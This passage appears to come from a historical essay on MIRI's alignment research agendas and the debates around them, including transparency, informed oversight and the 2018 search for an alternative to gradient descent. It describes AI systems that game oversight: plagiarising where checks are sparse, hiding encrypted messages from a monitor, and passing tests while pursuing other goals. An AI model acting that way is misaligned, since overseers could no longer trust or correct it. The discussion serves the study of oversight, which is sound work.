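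Soares thought people manage such changes because they reason outwards from the middle. They start with objects such as rocks, learn that rocks consist of atoms, later learn about particles and fields, and are never certain they have reached the lowest level. He wanted an algorithm that builds models with several levels in this way, so that a goal stated at one level still applies after a discovery at another. Nobody knew how to write such an algorithm, even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

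Arbital predicts that a practical system will run into the problem long before it discovers new physics, because the problem arises whenever the system finds a more efficient way to represent the same thing. Even if researchers correctly identify where a trained network represents diamond, further training may change the representation and make their label wrong.

A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the difficulty comes from the toy example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which everyone already agreed was a dead end for complicated human values. In the commenter's view, a system that had learned the meaning of "programmer" from experience could use the same learning process to update that meaning when its model of physics changed. The commenter added that everyone they had talked to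 at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that they knew of no published account of it. They still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

The objection is strong against definitions written by hand. But a system meant to learn what diamond is might instead learn to recognise pictures of diamonds, and somebody still has to find out which it has learned.

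### Who does the inspecting

In the diamond argument, the AI system itself has to inspect its world model to find the carbon atoms, just as the river-cleaning system had to find the river. People do not need to understand the model for this to work.

*MIRI's Approach* connects this to inspection by people only in a footnote. Soares writes there that a formal account of how to search by modelled facts, rather than by expected sensor readings, would probably improve understanding of what "programmer-inspectable reasoning" requires. He gives no argument for this hope.

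Arbital goes further and suggests restricting the agent to a "transparent prior", a language for hypotheses that is rich enough to describe any environment but in which people know where to look for categories and causes. The winning hypothesis might then contain diamond as category number 803,844. Programmers could inspect the model and pick out that category, although they might have to look again after every change in the model's ontology. The problem might be manageable in practice if they could read the changes fast enough, or if most changes left some levels of the model unchanged.

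One candidate for such a language is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how variables influence one another over time. It would at least let a program look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. But Arbital warns that such a network might only be able to represent the world naturally by simulating some other program, which would hide the diamonds again. Muehlhauser had raised a similar worry about large Bayesian networks in 2013.

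Soares complains that researchers were improving neural networks without a solid idea of what went on inside them, but he says in the next sentence that these shortcomings "are being addressed over time". He notes that many AI researchers were working on transparency tools for neural networks, and many more on theoretical foundations for deep learning. He therefore probably did not think trained networks were unreadable in principle. But his position is much weaker than the readability claim, because he does not say how far the tools would get. He also does not propose that MIRI help build them. One of his criteria for choosing problems was that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them, and he had noted that other people were already working on transparency tools.

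He describes MIRI's aim in similar language, as supplying tools with which people could "inspect and analyze" a superhuman search process before using it. By tools he means concepts and theorems, and his example is probability theory, though out of context the description could be mistaken for one of interpretability research.

In the post, Soares also expects any highly reliable AI system to need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency". This is a weak form of the design claim because it allows other components that people do not fully understand, much as Yudkowsky had been willing to accept an opaque vision module. Soares also says that MIRI's results should be useful whatever architecture early intelligent machines have. MIRI's next agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), dealt with machine learning systems directly.

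### Whether inspection needs theory first

Soares supposes that neural network researchers had never had a formal understanding of probability. He thinks they could probably have got quite far anyway, with half-formed replacements for many of its ideas. But they would have been unable to do certain things, such as checking whether a system gives some possibility a prior probability of zero, the prior being the probability before any evidence comes in. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to

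prior probability of the hypothesis × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

If the prior is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence, so the system can never learn that the hypothesis is true.

The agent that believes only in classical atoms has this defect, because it gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks. A person who knows Bayes's rule can see what is missing from its list of hypotheses and predict the failure without running the agent. Without that knowledge, they could read every line of the code and not realise that anything was wrong. This is a good reason to think that theory helps inspectors know what to look for.

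Soares concludes that researchers without probability theory would "have a harder time designing highly reliable AI algorithms". He does not quite say that inspection is impossible without theory, and his argument does not show it. The agenda is more demanding. In its original version, Soares and Fallenstein write that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first". In the retitled version, they require less theory, asking only that "certain theoretical insights come first" and saying that the theory would make it "markedly" rather than "drastically" easier to design aligned systems. But they still treat some theory as a requirement, since they add that designing such systems has "theoretical prerequisites" beyond what is needed to design misaligned ones.

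The diamond example supports a narrower conclusion than either version, namely that a system with a goal about the world needs some way of getting from its model to the things the goal is about. It does not show that people must have a theory of this connection before they can build it, since a system might learn it from data. A later proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, starts from a very large network trained on several kinds of data and relies on the concepts the network has already formed. Developers would then try to make the AI value diamonds early in its training, without having to write a definition of carbon.

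If that works, researchers could look for the network's representation of diamond by experiment. They would need to solve ontology identification for one network rather than for every possible program, and mechanistic interpretability is a natural way to attempt it. Someone who took the diamond problem seriously in 2015 could therefore welcome interpretability later without giving up any of the original argument. Researchers would still need to decide what counts as finding the right concept, and theory might well help with that.

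Soares also appeals to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were computers, Andrey Kolmogorov formalized probability, and Shannon described ideal chess 46 years before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. These cases show that theory can come first and be useful, but they are all successes, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that application came before theory in many other cases. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong discussion of the 2014 document, a reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could precede advanced AI. The reader thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

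### The exchange with Jacob Cannell

The sharpest criticism of Soares's *MIRI's Approach* came from Jacob Cannell, in the comments on the LessWrong copy. Cannell thought the post reflected an old view of computer science, in which the goal is always an exact solution. He compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people choose between methods by trying them out. Nobody in graphics bothers to prove that a new technique is better than an old one, he said, because the trade-offs are too complex to analyse.

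He proposed treating safety the same way. Developers could test a population of a hundred childlike AGIs long before any system was superintelligent, and keep the safest designs as the population grew larger and more capable. He also thought unlimited computing power might make the diamond problem harder to think about, because it encourages people to define values over a very complicated model of the far future, whereas children start with small models and develop their values and understanding together.

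Soares answered that he did not expect exact solutions either. Even AIXI never works out its environment exactly, and he would be "astonished" if the right account of world-modelling did not rely heavily on statistics. On testing, he endorsed another commenter's reply that developers need safety guarantees that stay strong when the system gets more resources. Cannell responded that experiments at increasing scale were the best anyone could do. The weakness of Cannell's plan, which the machine learning researcher David Scott Krueger raised in the same thread, is that a system may behave well only while it is weak. Krueger also pointed out that researchers understood their training methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods found, which are what matters for safety.

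Soares denied that "no exact solutions" implies "only complicated heuristics". His example was the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical sentences with the help of many improvised rules. Their builders could have said that nobody would ever find anything simpler to analyse, since the world is uncertain and full of special cases. Soares thought they would have been wrong, because they lacked concepts that Judea Pearl and others later supplied. He said Pearl's graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, had replaced a whole class of improvised solutions, and he believed AI was still missing other tools of the same importance.

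Cannell disputed the history. As he remembered it, graphical models quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades. Neural networks finally displaced those systems across most of the field. They are more complex than the systems they replace, but training generates the complexity automatically, so the code that people write is much simpler. If this is right, Soares's example shows that finding a missing concept can make a field clearer, but not that the field's most successful systems will be built on it.

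Kaj Sotala, another commenter, questioned whether the diamond problem was well posed. AIXI can have one true model of the world, so it matters a great deal if that model turns out to contain no carbon atoms. A system with limited resources instead switches between rough and detailed models as needed, and it builds the detailed ones to serve goals it already has at the rough level. Sotala thought the real problem was keeping these models properly connected, that anyone building AGI would have to solve it, and that machine learning experiments were the best way to do so. Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, added "+1". Sotala's version makes the problem look less like a missing piece of theory, but connections that are good enough to make a system capable may not be good enough to preserve its goals.

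Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future, who knows how to build AGI, how the AGI models the world at several levels. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up the system and feed it data, and then to say something like "let me walk you through" how it discovers general relativity. He wasn't sure whether Cannell expected a different answer, perhaps that the programmer didn't know either and that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

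Cannell did not accept that answer. He imagined a future programmer who would use various neural networks, some modelled on the brain, but would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". This programmer could point to the latest change in a goal as it spread through the system. The two men disagreed about whether AI needed new theory, but both expected its builders to understand what they had built.

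Today's strongest systems come closest to an answer that neither Cannell nor Soares gave. Developers choose a network, train it for a long time on a vast amount of data, and find that it has learned a great deal about the world. Cannell was right that neural networks would become the dominant approach and that training would supply the complexity. Researchers can now read parts of what such networks represent, but nobody has the running view of a system's goals that he described. Soares was right that developers would set up a system and feed it data, but wrong to expect that anyone who could do this could also explain the result.

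His mistake weakens the case for theory less than it may seem. Soares and Fallenstein had already accepted that poorly understood heuristics might produce smarter-than-human systems, and they warned that people would probably be unable to align them. The diamond maximiser also did not have to be a forecast of real AI. In a later post, *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, Soares explained that he did not expect practical AIs to be neatly organised around a single objective, and wrote that the first minds people make will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess".

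## The 2016 machine learning agenda and the dispute over messy systems

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares had treated neural networks as tools for problems that people could already solve in principle. Less than a year later, half of MIRI's research team began to ask how to make AI safe if methods like these produced general intelligence. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, wrote in the May announcement (MIRI, 2016) that recent progress in deep learning suggested fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch planned to spend most of their time on the project for at least a year. She credited many of the first ideas to Yudkowsky and to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher outside MIRI, and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions. Amodei and Steinhardt had been among MIRI's critics at the 2013 meeting.

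When MIRI took questions from the public in October 2016, Soares said the machine learning agenda was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, rather than a shift in strategy (MIRI, 2016). Half of the team's time still went to the older programme, which made no assumption about whether advanced AI would resemble current machine learning.

### Eight problems

The full agenda followed in July. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe eight problems. Some concern giving a system the right goal, and others concern limiting the damage if the goal is slightly wrong:

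- inductive ambiguity identification, or noticing when the training examples do not settle a new case, and asking a person;
- robust human imitation, or doing what a trusted person would do in a difficult task;
- informed oversight, or acting in ways that an overseer can judge accurately;
- generalizable environmental goals, or pursuing a result in the world instead of the sensor readings that usually go with it;
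- conservative concepts, or producing normal examples of a thing and avoiding odd ones, such as extremely small burritos;
- impact measures, or achieving a goal with few side effects;
- mild optimization, or stopping once the goal is achieved well enough;
- averting instrumental incentives, or having no reason to deceive the operators or compete with them for resources.

The environmental goals problem adapts the diamond problem to learned systems. The agenda also includes a version of Yudkowsky's tank story in which the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. The remedy is a classifier that detects that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and requests guidance, which would not require anyone to understand its weights. Of the eight problems, informed oversight is the most closely related to human understanding of a system.

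### Informed oversight

Christiano had proposed agents that learn to take whatever actions a human overseer would rate highly. The proposal assumes that an intelligent overseer with enough time can judge the work of a simpler system. Taylor and colleagues argue that this can fail even when the overseer is much more intelligent than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They imagine a system that learns from human novels and has to write original ones. It could reword an existing novel so that a text search finds no match, although anyone who compared the two books side by side would see the copying.

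Some invented numbers show why training might encourage this. Suppose an editor gives the system's own stories 6 points out of 10 and would give a disguised copy of a good story 9 points, or 0 if they recognised it as a copy. If p is the probability that the editor catches the copying, then

expected score for copying = 9 × (1 − p)

This is more than 6 whenever p is less than 1/3. If the system could have copied any of 100,000 stories and the editor has time to compare its work with 100 of them, p is 0.001 and copying earns 8.991 points on average. A reward based on the editor's scores will therefore teach the system to plagiarise. A cleverer editor might compare stories faster, but would still have to check a third of them to remove the incentive, while the system only has to pick one to copy.

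Taylor and colleagues add a case in which checking the output doesn't help. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages to system C in the least significant bits of the image, which should be random. If A encrypts its messages with C's public key, only C can read them, and to B they look like random bits. Even if B is far more intelligent than A, it has no effective way to tell a picture with a message from one without. Someone who could follow A's computation would at least have a chance of seeing the encryption.

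Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. For a story, the report could list the works the story copies or refers to, so the editor would need to make only a few comparisons. But a system that maximizes only the story's score has no reason to name its source, since an honest report would reduce that score from 8.991 points to 0. Taylor and colleagues want the system to give an informative report even when this lowers its score, and they call training for both aims an open question. An editor who cannot tell whether a list is complete cannot reliably reward completeness. It is also unclear what a report should contain, since a list of literary sources would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages or an offence nobody anticipated.

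### Transparency tools beside theory

Tools that show what happens inside a system could help because they do not depend on its honesty. In the plagiarism example, suppose a tool finds ten stories that the network may have drawn on, and the true source is among them nine times out of ten. Then p rises to 0.9, copying earns 0.9 points on average, and the system scores higher by writing its own stories. Any p above 1/3 is enough. However, this assumes that the system doesn't learn to copy in ways the tool misses.

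The agenda surveys several kinds of transparency research. Researchers had preliminary techniques for visualizing what neural networks represent. Other methods treat the system as a black box and report which features of an input mattered most to a particular decision, for instance by fitting a simple linear formula to the system's behaviour near that input. Taylor and colleagues doubted that black-box methods would necessarily scale to highly capable systems. The four-weight network described earlier shows one limitation. Near x = 3, its output rises by 1 when x does, but so does the output of the altered network that returns x instead of its absolute value, so a linear formula fitted there would be the same for both. The agenda also covers models that are transparent by construction, such as Bayesian networks and short lists of rules for medical predictions.

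Taylor and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, called more transparent machine learning "a good first step" towards human oversight of complex systems, but they did not think it was enough. They wrote that existing work had not dealt with highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors or get around their checks, and that researchers did not yet know what formal or statistical guarantees to ask for. They did not insist that systems be transparent by design, since their survey also covers tools for reading opaque ones.

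The agenda also did not offer these tools as a replacement for agent theory. Taylor and colleagues describe the 2014 programme as valuable and say that alignment will need both theoretical and applied research. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, describes informed oversight as designing more transparent systems. It also warns that without a basic formal theory of reliable reasoning, alignment will be "a much more difficult task". This is weaker than the original 2014 agenda's claim that theory must come first.

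### What became of the agenda

The project was a major programme for about a year. In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update (MIRI, 2016), Soares expected modest progress from it and said the work was too new to predict breakthroughs. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rates progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and places most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. Soares had predicted 3 for each in 2016, but error tolerance scored 1 and value specification scored 2. He predicted only 1 for each in 2017.

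MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, four other researchers had joined and the institute's priorities had shifted. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still calls the agenda's problems highly important but says the institute had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It adds that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms, but does not say whether they left because the work was going badly or the work shrank because they left.

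In the same 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected general AI sooner, and that this made general AI more likely to resemble current machine learning. It dropped the agenda anyway and put more of its effort into new, unpublished research. Outside MIRI, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* had some influence on later work on learned systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal to train agents with reward functions learned from human feedback, cites it as one source of the problem definitions used in the proposal.

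### Whether messy systems can be aligned

The agenda left open whether anyone could align a powerful system that a search had produced and nobody understood in detail. Christiano thought it might be possible, and MIRI's senior researchers mostly doubted it. In early 2017 Taylor wrote two accounts of the views behind this disagreement, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to both. She used "MIRI" to mean a combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the 2014 agenda. Soares confirmed that the reasons she listed for studying agent theory resembled his own.

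Taylor distinguishes the reasoning that designers understand from the reasoning that it gives rise to. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, designers understood the search through possible moves and the training procedure. They did not understand, by default, whatever the trained network did to judge a move. She then sets out the worry behind MIRI's theoretical work, which she calls highly reliable agent design:

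1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI development continues as usual, the planning will not happen in the part that designers understand.
3. It will therefore happen in a part that they don't understand.
4. A planner that arises in this way will probably have a more or less arbitrary goal.
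5. The first such systems will therefore work against human interests and cause a catastrophe.

The best support for this argument is a problem Yudkowsky had illustrated with his smile-producing AI. A planner with the wrong goal may still do well on every test, because doing well helps it survive and gain influence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose conversation with Taylor prompted her account, suggested that training would often push goals towards something reasonable. A commenter on the post replied that very different final goals lead to similar behaviour along the way, so training may not distinguish between them. Cotton-Barratt was more doubtful about the argument's first step, because he thought early powerful systems might plan only within limited domains, like AlphaGo, which has no conception of the physical world.

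MIRI's proposed solution was to work out what good reasoning consists of and build AI that reasons that way transparently. If a system approximates an ideal procedure that people understand, they can explain why it takes an action. Taylor writes that without such a procedure, it is hard to imagine what other explanation could justify confidence in the system's goals. She gives the example of a neural network trained to predict mathematical facts. It might predict them very well, but its designers would be just as confused about how to reason under logical uncertainty, because the network would do that reasoning inside a black box.

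Soares corrected one part of this account. He thought developers could build highly capable AI without a theory of good reasoning, and said he would be less worried if they needed one. He thought such a theory would help people design systems whose planning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". This is close to the design claim, although he said only that the alternative is much harder to align, not impossible.

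Christiano argued that because safety researchers are a small minority, they are unlikely to discover better ways of building AI than everyone else. He thought that if safe AI had to use different methods from ordinary AI, it would probably be less capable, and people would be tempted to use the unsafe kind. He therefore wanted to turn whatever methods the industry was using into equally capable, aligned ones. For example, if gradient descent finds weights that score well on some measure of competence, researchers should look for a version that finds weights that score well on both competence and alignment. If they could not align a method, he hoped they would find a clear reason, which would help persuade others that the method was dangerous.

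He also thought that humans could supervise a system they could not follow in real time. A person might spend a day examining a decision that took the AI one second, if only a small fraction of decisions needed this. Earlier AI systems that had passed inspection could help people judge the next one. Taylor adds that the history of AI supports Christiano on one point, since the most effective systems have usually learned their rules of reasoning from data instead of having programmers write them.

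This is a strong argument for trying to align learned systems, but a weaker one for expecting to succeed. Christiano himself thought one case, an AI that models human judgements of translations and then searches for the translation that scores best, might make his most ambitious goal impossible. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about his approach, but thought that if it failed, the likely reason would be that finding one good design is far easier than finding a way to fix every bad one. Christiano and MIRI agreed on more than the dispute suggests. According to Taylor, Christiano mostly accepted that some simple rules of reasoning would work even on tasks without quick feedback, and he favoured theoretical work on finding them.

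Interpreting trained networks played only a small part in the debate. Taylor mentions neural network transparency as a useful research topic, but she lists it under the hopeful case, in which planning stays in the part of the system that designers understand. It seems at least as useful when planning happens elsewhere in the system. Her argument concerns reasoning that designers do not understand "by default", and a successful interpretation method would change that default. The argument that messy systems are dangerous therefore does not show that they must stay opaque.

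The two sides never settled the dispute. In October 2016, Soares said they disagreed about how hard it is to align a system without a correct, principled understanding of how it does its abstract reasoning. He attributed much of the disagreement to differing mathematical intuitions. The summary of a later AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, still describes many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

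### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had to decide how much of this theory deserved funding. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but no version captured MIRI's views well or convinced them. So in 2017 he assessed a simpler argument: people who do not know how an AI should reason will make many design mistakes, and even minor mistakes in an advanced system are likely to be catastrophic.

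Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal agents, including AIXI, were unsatisfactory in most of the ways MIRI said, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about any advanced AI without a description of how it works that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that description, and put the chance that it would apply to early advanced systems at roughly 25%. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. He wrote that one might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor without learning anything useful about how the network works or fails.

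He was also troubled that few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who took the risks seriously. Given both doubts, he estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research.

His preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human examples or win human approval, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. He also wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting in them. The systems would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a vague one is enough to tell that the user does not want to be killed. If the lack of a deeper theory mattered, he expected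 some informative failures in weaker systems before it was too late, though he accepted that some dangerous behaviour would appear only in very capable ones.

His case depends on developers being able to verify that the system actually reasons in the approved way, which is again the problem of informed oversight. An AI that has learned to write down acceptable steps may choose its actions by some other process, and an overseer who sees only the steps may not notice.

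Soares called the assessment a solid summary and objected mainly to its picture of what MIRI was trying to do. He did not expect an AI to need bug-free code or a proof of safety. He feared design choices that look small early on but make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the programming language C with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely either not build general AI at all, or see plainly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

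He conceded that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was partly because it combined ideas the field already used. As in *MIRI's Approach*, he preferred the example of probability theory, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. This answers the charge that basic theory never helps, but not Dewey's doubt about whether MIRI's particular theory would apply to the systems people would build.

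Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied to the comparison with Christiano's approach. Christiano had described his own view on whether the approach could work as "something like 50-50" and MIRI's as "obviously not". Bensinger thought this was about right. But he said that training a series of ever more intelligent systems to supervise one another looked harder to Soares than MIRI's own research, so Soares did not see MIRI as rejecting easy methods in favour of a hard one.

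Another commenter thought Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it, and Dewey granted that the point had some merit. The commenter added that the four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's earlier MIRI grant were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who all had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach. Dewey had called his advisers' opinion probably his biggest single piece of evidence about how AI researchers saw the work, but that evidence, though informed, was not independent of the alternative he preferred.

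Dewey still wanted some of MIRI's theoretical work to continue, because few others would do it and he respected the judgement of MIRI's staff. He thought the institute was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million in general support (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

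Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The industry's later reliance on neural networks supports his doubts about whether the theory would apply, but it does not show that training on human examples and approval will keep much more powerful systems safe, a claim MIRI disputed.

In a comment on Dewey's post, Christiano argued that the two approaches shared some of the hardest problems. Solomonoff's ideal predictor and a trained neural network can each contain a hypothesis that performs well for a long time and then fails disastrously. He wrote that one plausible remedy was to find a way to "peer inside the previously-opaque hypotheses", and he thought this would probably work for machine learning models too. The commenter who had questioned Dewey's comparison preferred looking for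 a better ideal of induction to patching a faulty one, and hoped that MIRI's theory might eventually draw mainstream research away from opaque designs altogether.

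## The 2018 search for a transparent alternative to gradient descent

While Dewey was weighing the case for agent theory, MIRI's leaders were already putting much of their effort into a new research programme, which they had started in 2017 based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The researchers wanted another way of building learning systems, one that people could understand from the start. The programme was MIRI's most direct attempt to act on the design claim. In its 2018 update, MIRI explained its reasoning at length but withheld the technical details.

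### Three themes

The first of the programme's three themes was a search for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Optimisation means searching a range of possibilities for one that scores well. Gradient descent searches for a network's weights and scores them only by the error they produce, so it can produce a network that gives the right outputs in ways nobody understands. MIRI wanted a search whose results people could analyse, though the update does not describe one.

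The new method could be slower and harder to use than ordinary machine learning. Soares wrote that MIRI's algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". But MIRI wanted the method to apply as broadly as gradient descent, which can train one network to translate and another to play Go.

The second theme was finding parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". This seems to mean that people could recognise what the system was doing as a kind of thinking, such as comparing two plans, and not just follow the arithmetic. MIRI wanted to keep some connection with "subsymbolic" processing, in which a system works with quantities that do not individually stand for concepts. It did not want to return to the hand-written symbols of early AI.

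The third theme was to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had so far tried on a computer. The update does not name these problems, but it says the research might help answer whether there is a "loophole-free way" to put an upper limit on the optimisation that happens inside an optimiser. Suppose developers allow a system to consider only 1,000 plans. It could keep to the limit and still choose the plan "write a program that considers a billion plans", so a useful limit has to count that second search too.

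The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language that rejects many kinds of faulty programs before they run. MIRI could use good engineers for this software work, whereas agent theory had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers within two years. By the time of its 2019 fundraiser post, it had added eight, and a ninth was due to join in February (MIRI 2019).

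### Deconfusion

MIRI wanted "deconfusion" from this work and did not judge it by whether it produced useful software. Soares illustrated the idea with infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. Soares says that he was confused about infinity when he was ten, and that the best mathematicians in 1700 were too.

Georg Cantor's later work on infinite sets reveals the mistake. If you start with the whole numbers from 1 upwards, removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while removing only the even numbers leaves infinitely many. The two collections you removed are the same size in Cantor's sense, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. A student can learn this without being nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor, which is why Soares thought a small group could become less confused and then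 pass the result on to everyone else.

Soares believed that AI alignment still lacked the kind of clear concepts that Cantor had brought to the study of infinity. For example, it seems safe to run AlphaGo on an enormous computer, partly because it reasons only about a Go board, and some alignment problems appear only when a system reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what "reasoning about the real world" means. Ancient people reasoned perfectly well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. Soares asked why a hunter-gatherer's mental picture of a forest full of spirits should count as a small representation of reality when a chessboard does not. He suspected that the question was confused, and concluded that he could not yet state this part of the problem precisely.

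He said the same of "optimization" and "aiming", the words he needed to describe the whole problem. He would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if asked to explain them. He did not think this ignorance would stop anyone from building AGI, because evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding.

### Why better robustness would not be enough

Other safety researchers were trying to make existing systems robust to a wider range of situations. MIRI thought that even after major progress on robustness, an AGI built on principles like those behind 2018 systems "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

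Soares's reasons come from the same comparison with evolution. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, and it produced brains that want ice cream and invent birth control. Those brains' desires had gone along with reproduction in the past but were always distinct from it. Soares expected gradient descent to have a similar result, in which a large system trained to achieve one thing might come to aim internally at another.

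Greater robustness does not solve this problem, because a system with the wrong goal can pass its tests, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smile-producing AI. Even if better training cut failures from one test in 100 to one in a million, developers would still need to see what goal the system was pursuing.

This explains why Soares thought opacity mattered, but not why it had to last. Researchers might have learned to read the networks, and in 2015 he had written that other people were addressing the shortcomings of neural networks over time. His 2018 sentence is more pessimistic because it attributes opacity to the principles behind the systems. It comes closer than his earlier texts to denying that researchers could learn to read the networks, but the words "in practice" leave room for partial success, and the update does not discuss what interpretability research might achieve.

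### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The update is more favourable to deep learning in the passages where Soares explains why MIRI had decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. The decision depended on what kind of theory the research might produce, and he gives two models.

One is interval arithmetic. An ordinary calculator gives the square root of 2 as about 1.414. If the 2 came from a measurement that could be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, the calculator gives no warning that the answer is uncertain as well. Interval arithmetic works with both limits at once:

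√[1.9, 2.1] = [1.378, 1.450]

The calculation rounds the two results outwards, so the true answer must lie between them. This method is slower than the ordinary one, and people use it only because it guarantees a bound on the error. If MIRI's theory turned out like this, it would make alignment possible without making AI more powerful, and MIRI should publish it as widely as possible.

The other model is probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. It cannot classify images by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A theory of alignment that resembled it might eventually help people build more capable AI, including people with no interest in safety. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of theory a new idea would lead to, so he preferred to wait.

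He added that the danger would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how capable AI became, and most of their value would come from "direct applicability to deep-learning-based systems". Many people at MIRI considered such short timelines at least plausible, though they disagreed about them. In a footnote, he suggested that the easiest path to an AGI nobody can align may run through descendants of gradient descent and deep learning, and that "perhaps the same is true for alignable AGI".

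In the update, MIRI held that systems built on the principles of 2018 would be too opaque, but that some descendant of them might not be, so it did not claim that safe AI must abandon neural networks. MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent but allowed that its theory might be most useful as an addition to it. This position is weaker than the design claim and close to the view that people could make trained networks safe with the help of a good theory.

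### The outcome

Soares wrote in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". At the end of 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

He did not know why it had failed. Perhaps MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work stopped partly because it was too slow. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a slow project was worth giving up even if it might have succeeded eventually. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for "new angles of attack".

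Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the project. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. After the failure, MIRI said its leaders remained quite pessimistic about most existing proposals, and that its next projects would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. MIRI continued to support the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, according to a later strategy update in which it announced that it would prioritise policy and communications.

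MIRI published so little that outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers had a transparent method that worked on small problems but failed on larger ones, or never had a working method at all. Failure only on larger problems would suggest that transparency and capability are hard to combine, while never finding a working method would show little except that the problem is difficult. Soares's own uncertainty is a good reason not to treat the failure as proof that no alternative to gradient descent exists, especially since only one small institute worked on the project, for about three years.

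MIRI's public work from the same period does not help much, because MIRI warned that it did not represent its research as a whole. The public work mostly continued the older agent theory. For instance, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses, as with the diamond-making agent that believes only in classical atoms.

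MIRI had predicted some of these difficulties. In its 2018 update, it wrote that secrecy would make it harder to get scientific feedback and harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. It added that, for the moment, people would have to judge the progress mainly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The lack of evidence made the optimism of 2018 hard to check, and it also makes it hard to say why the project failed.

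### A readable algorithm with unreadable contents

A 2022 tweet by Yudkowsky again raised the question of whether a transparent alternative had ever been available. The tweet was about securing AI against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). He put GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, among the "inscrutable" systems that "mortal humans" could not hope to align, and readers wondered what he would have preferred.

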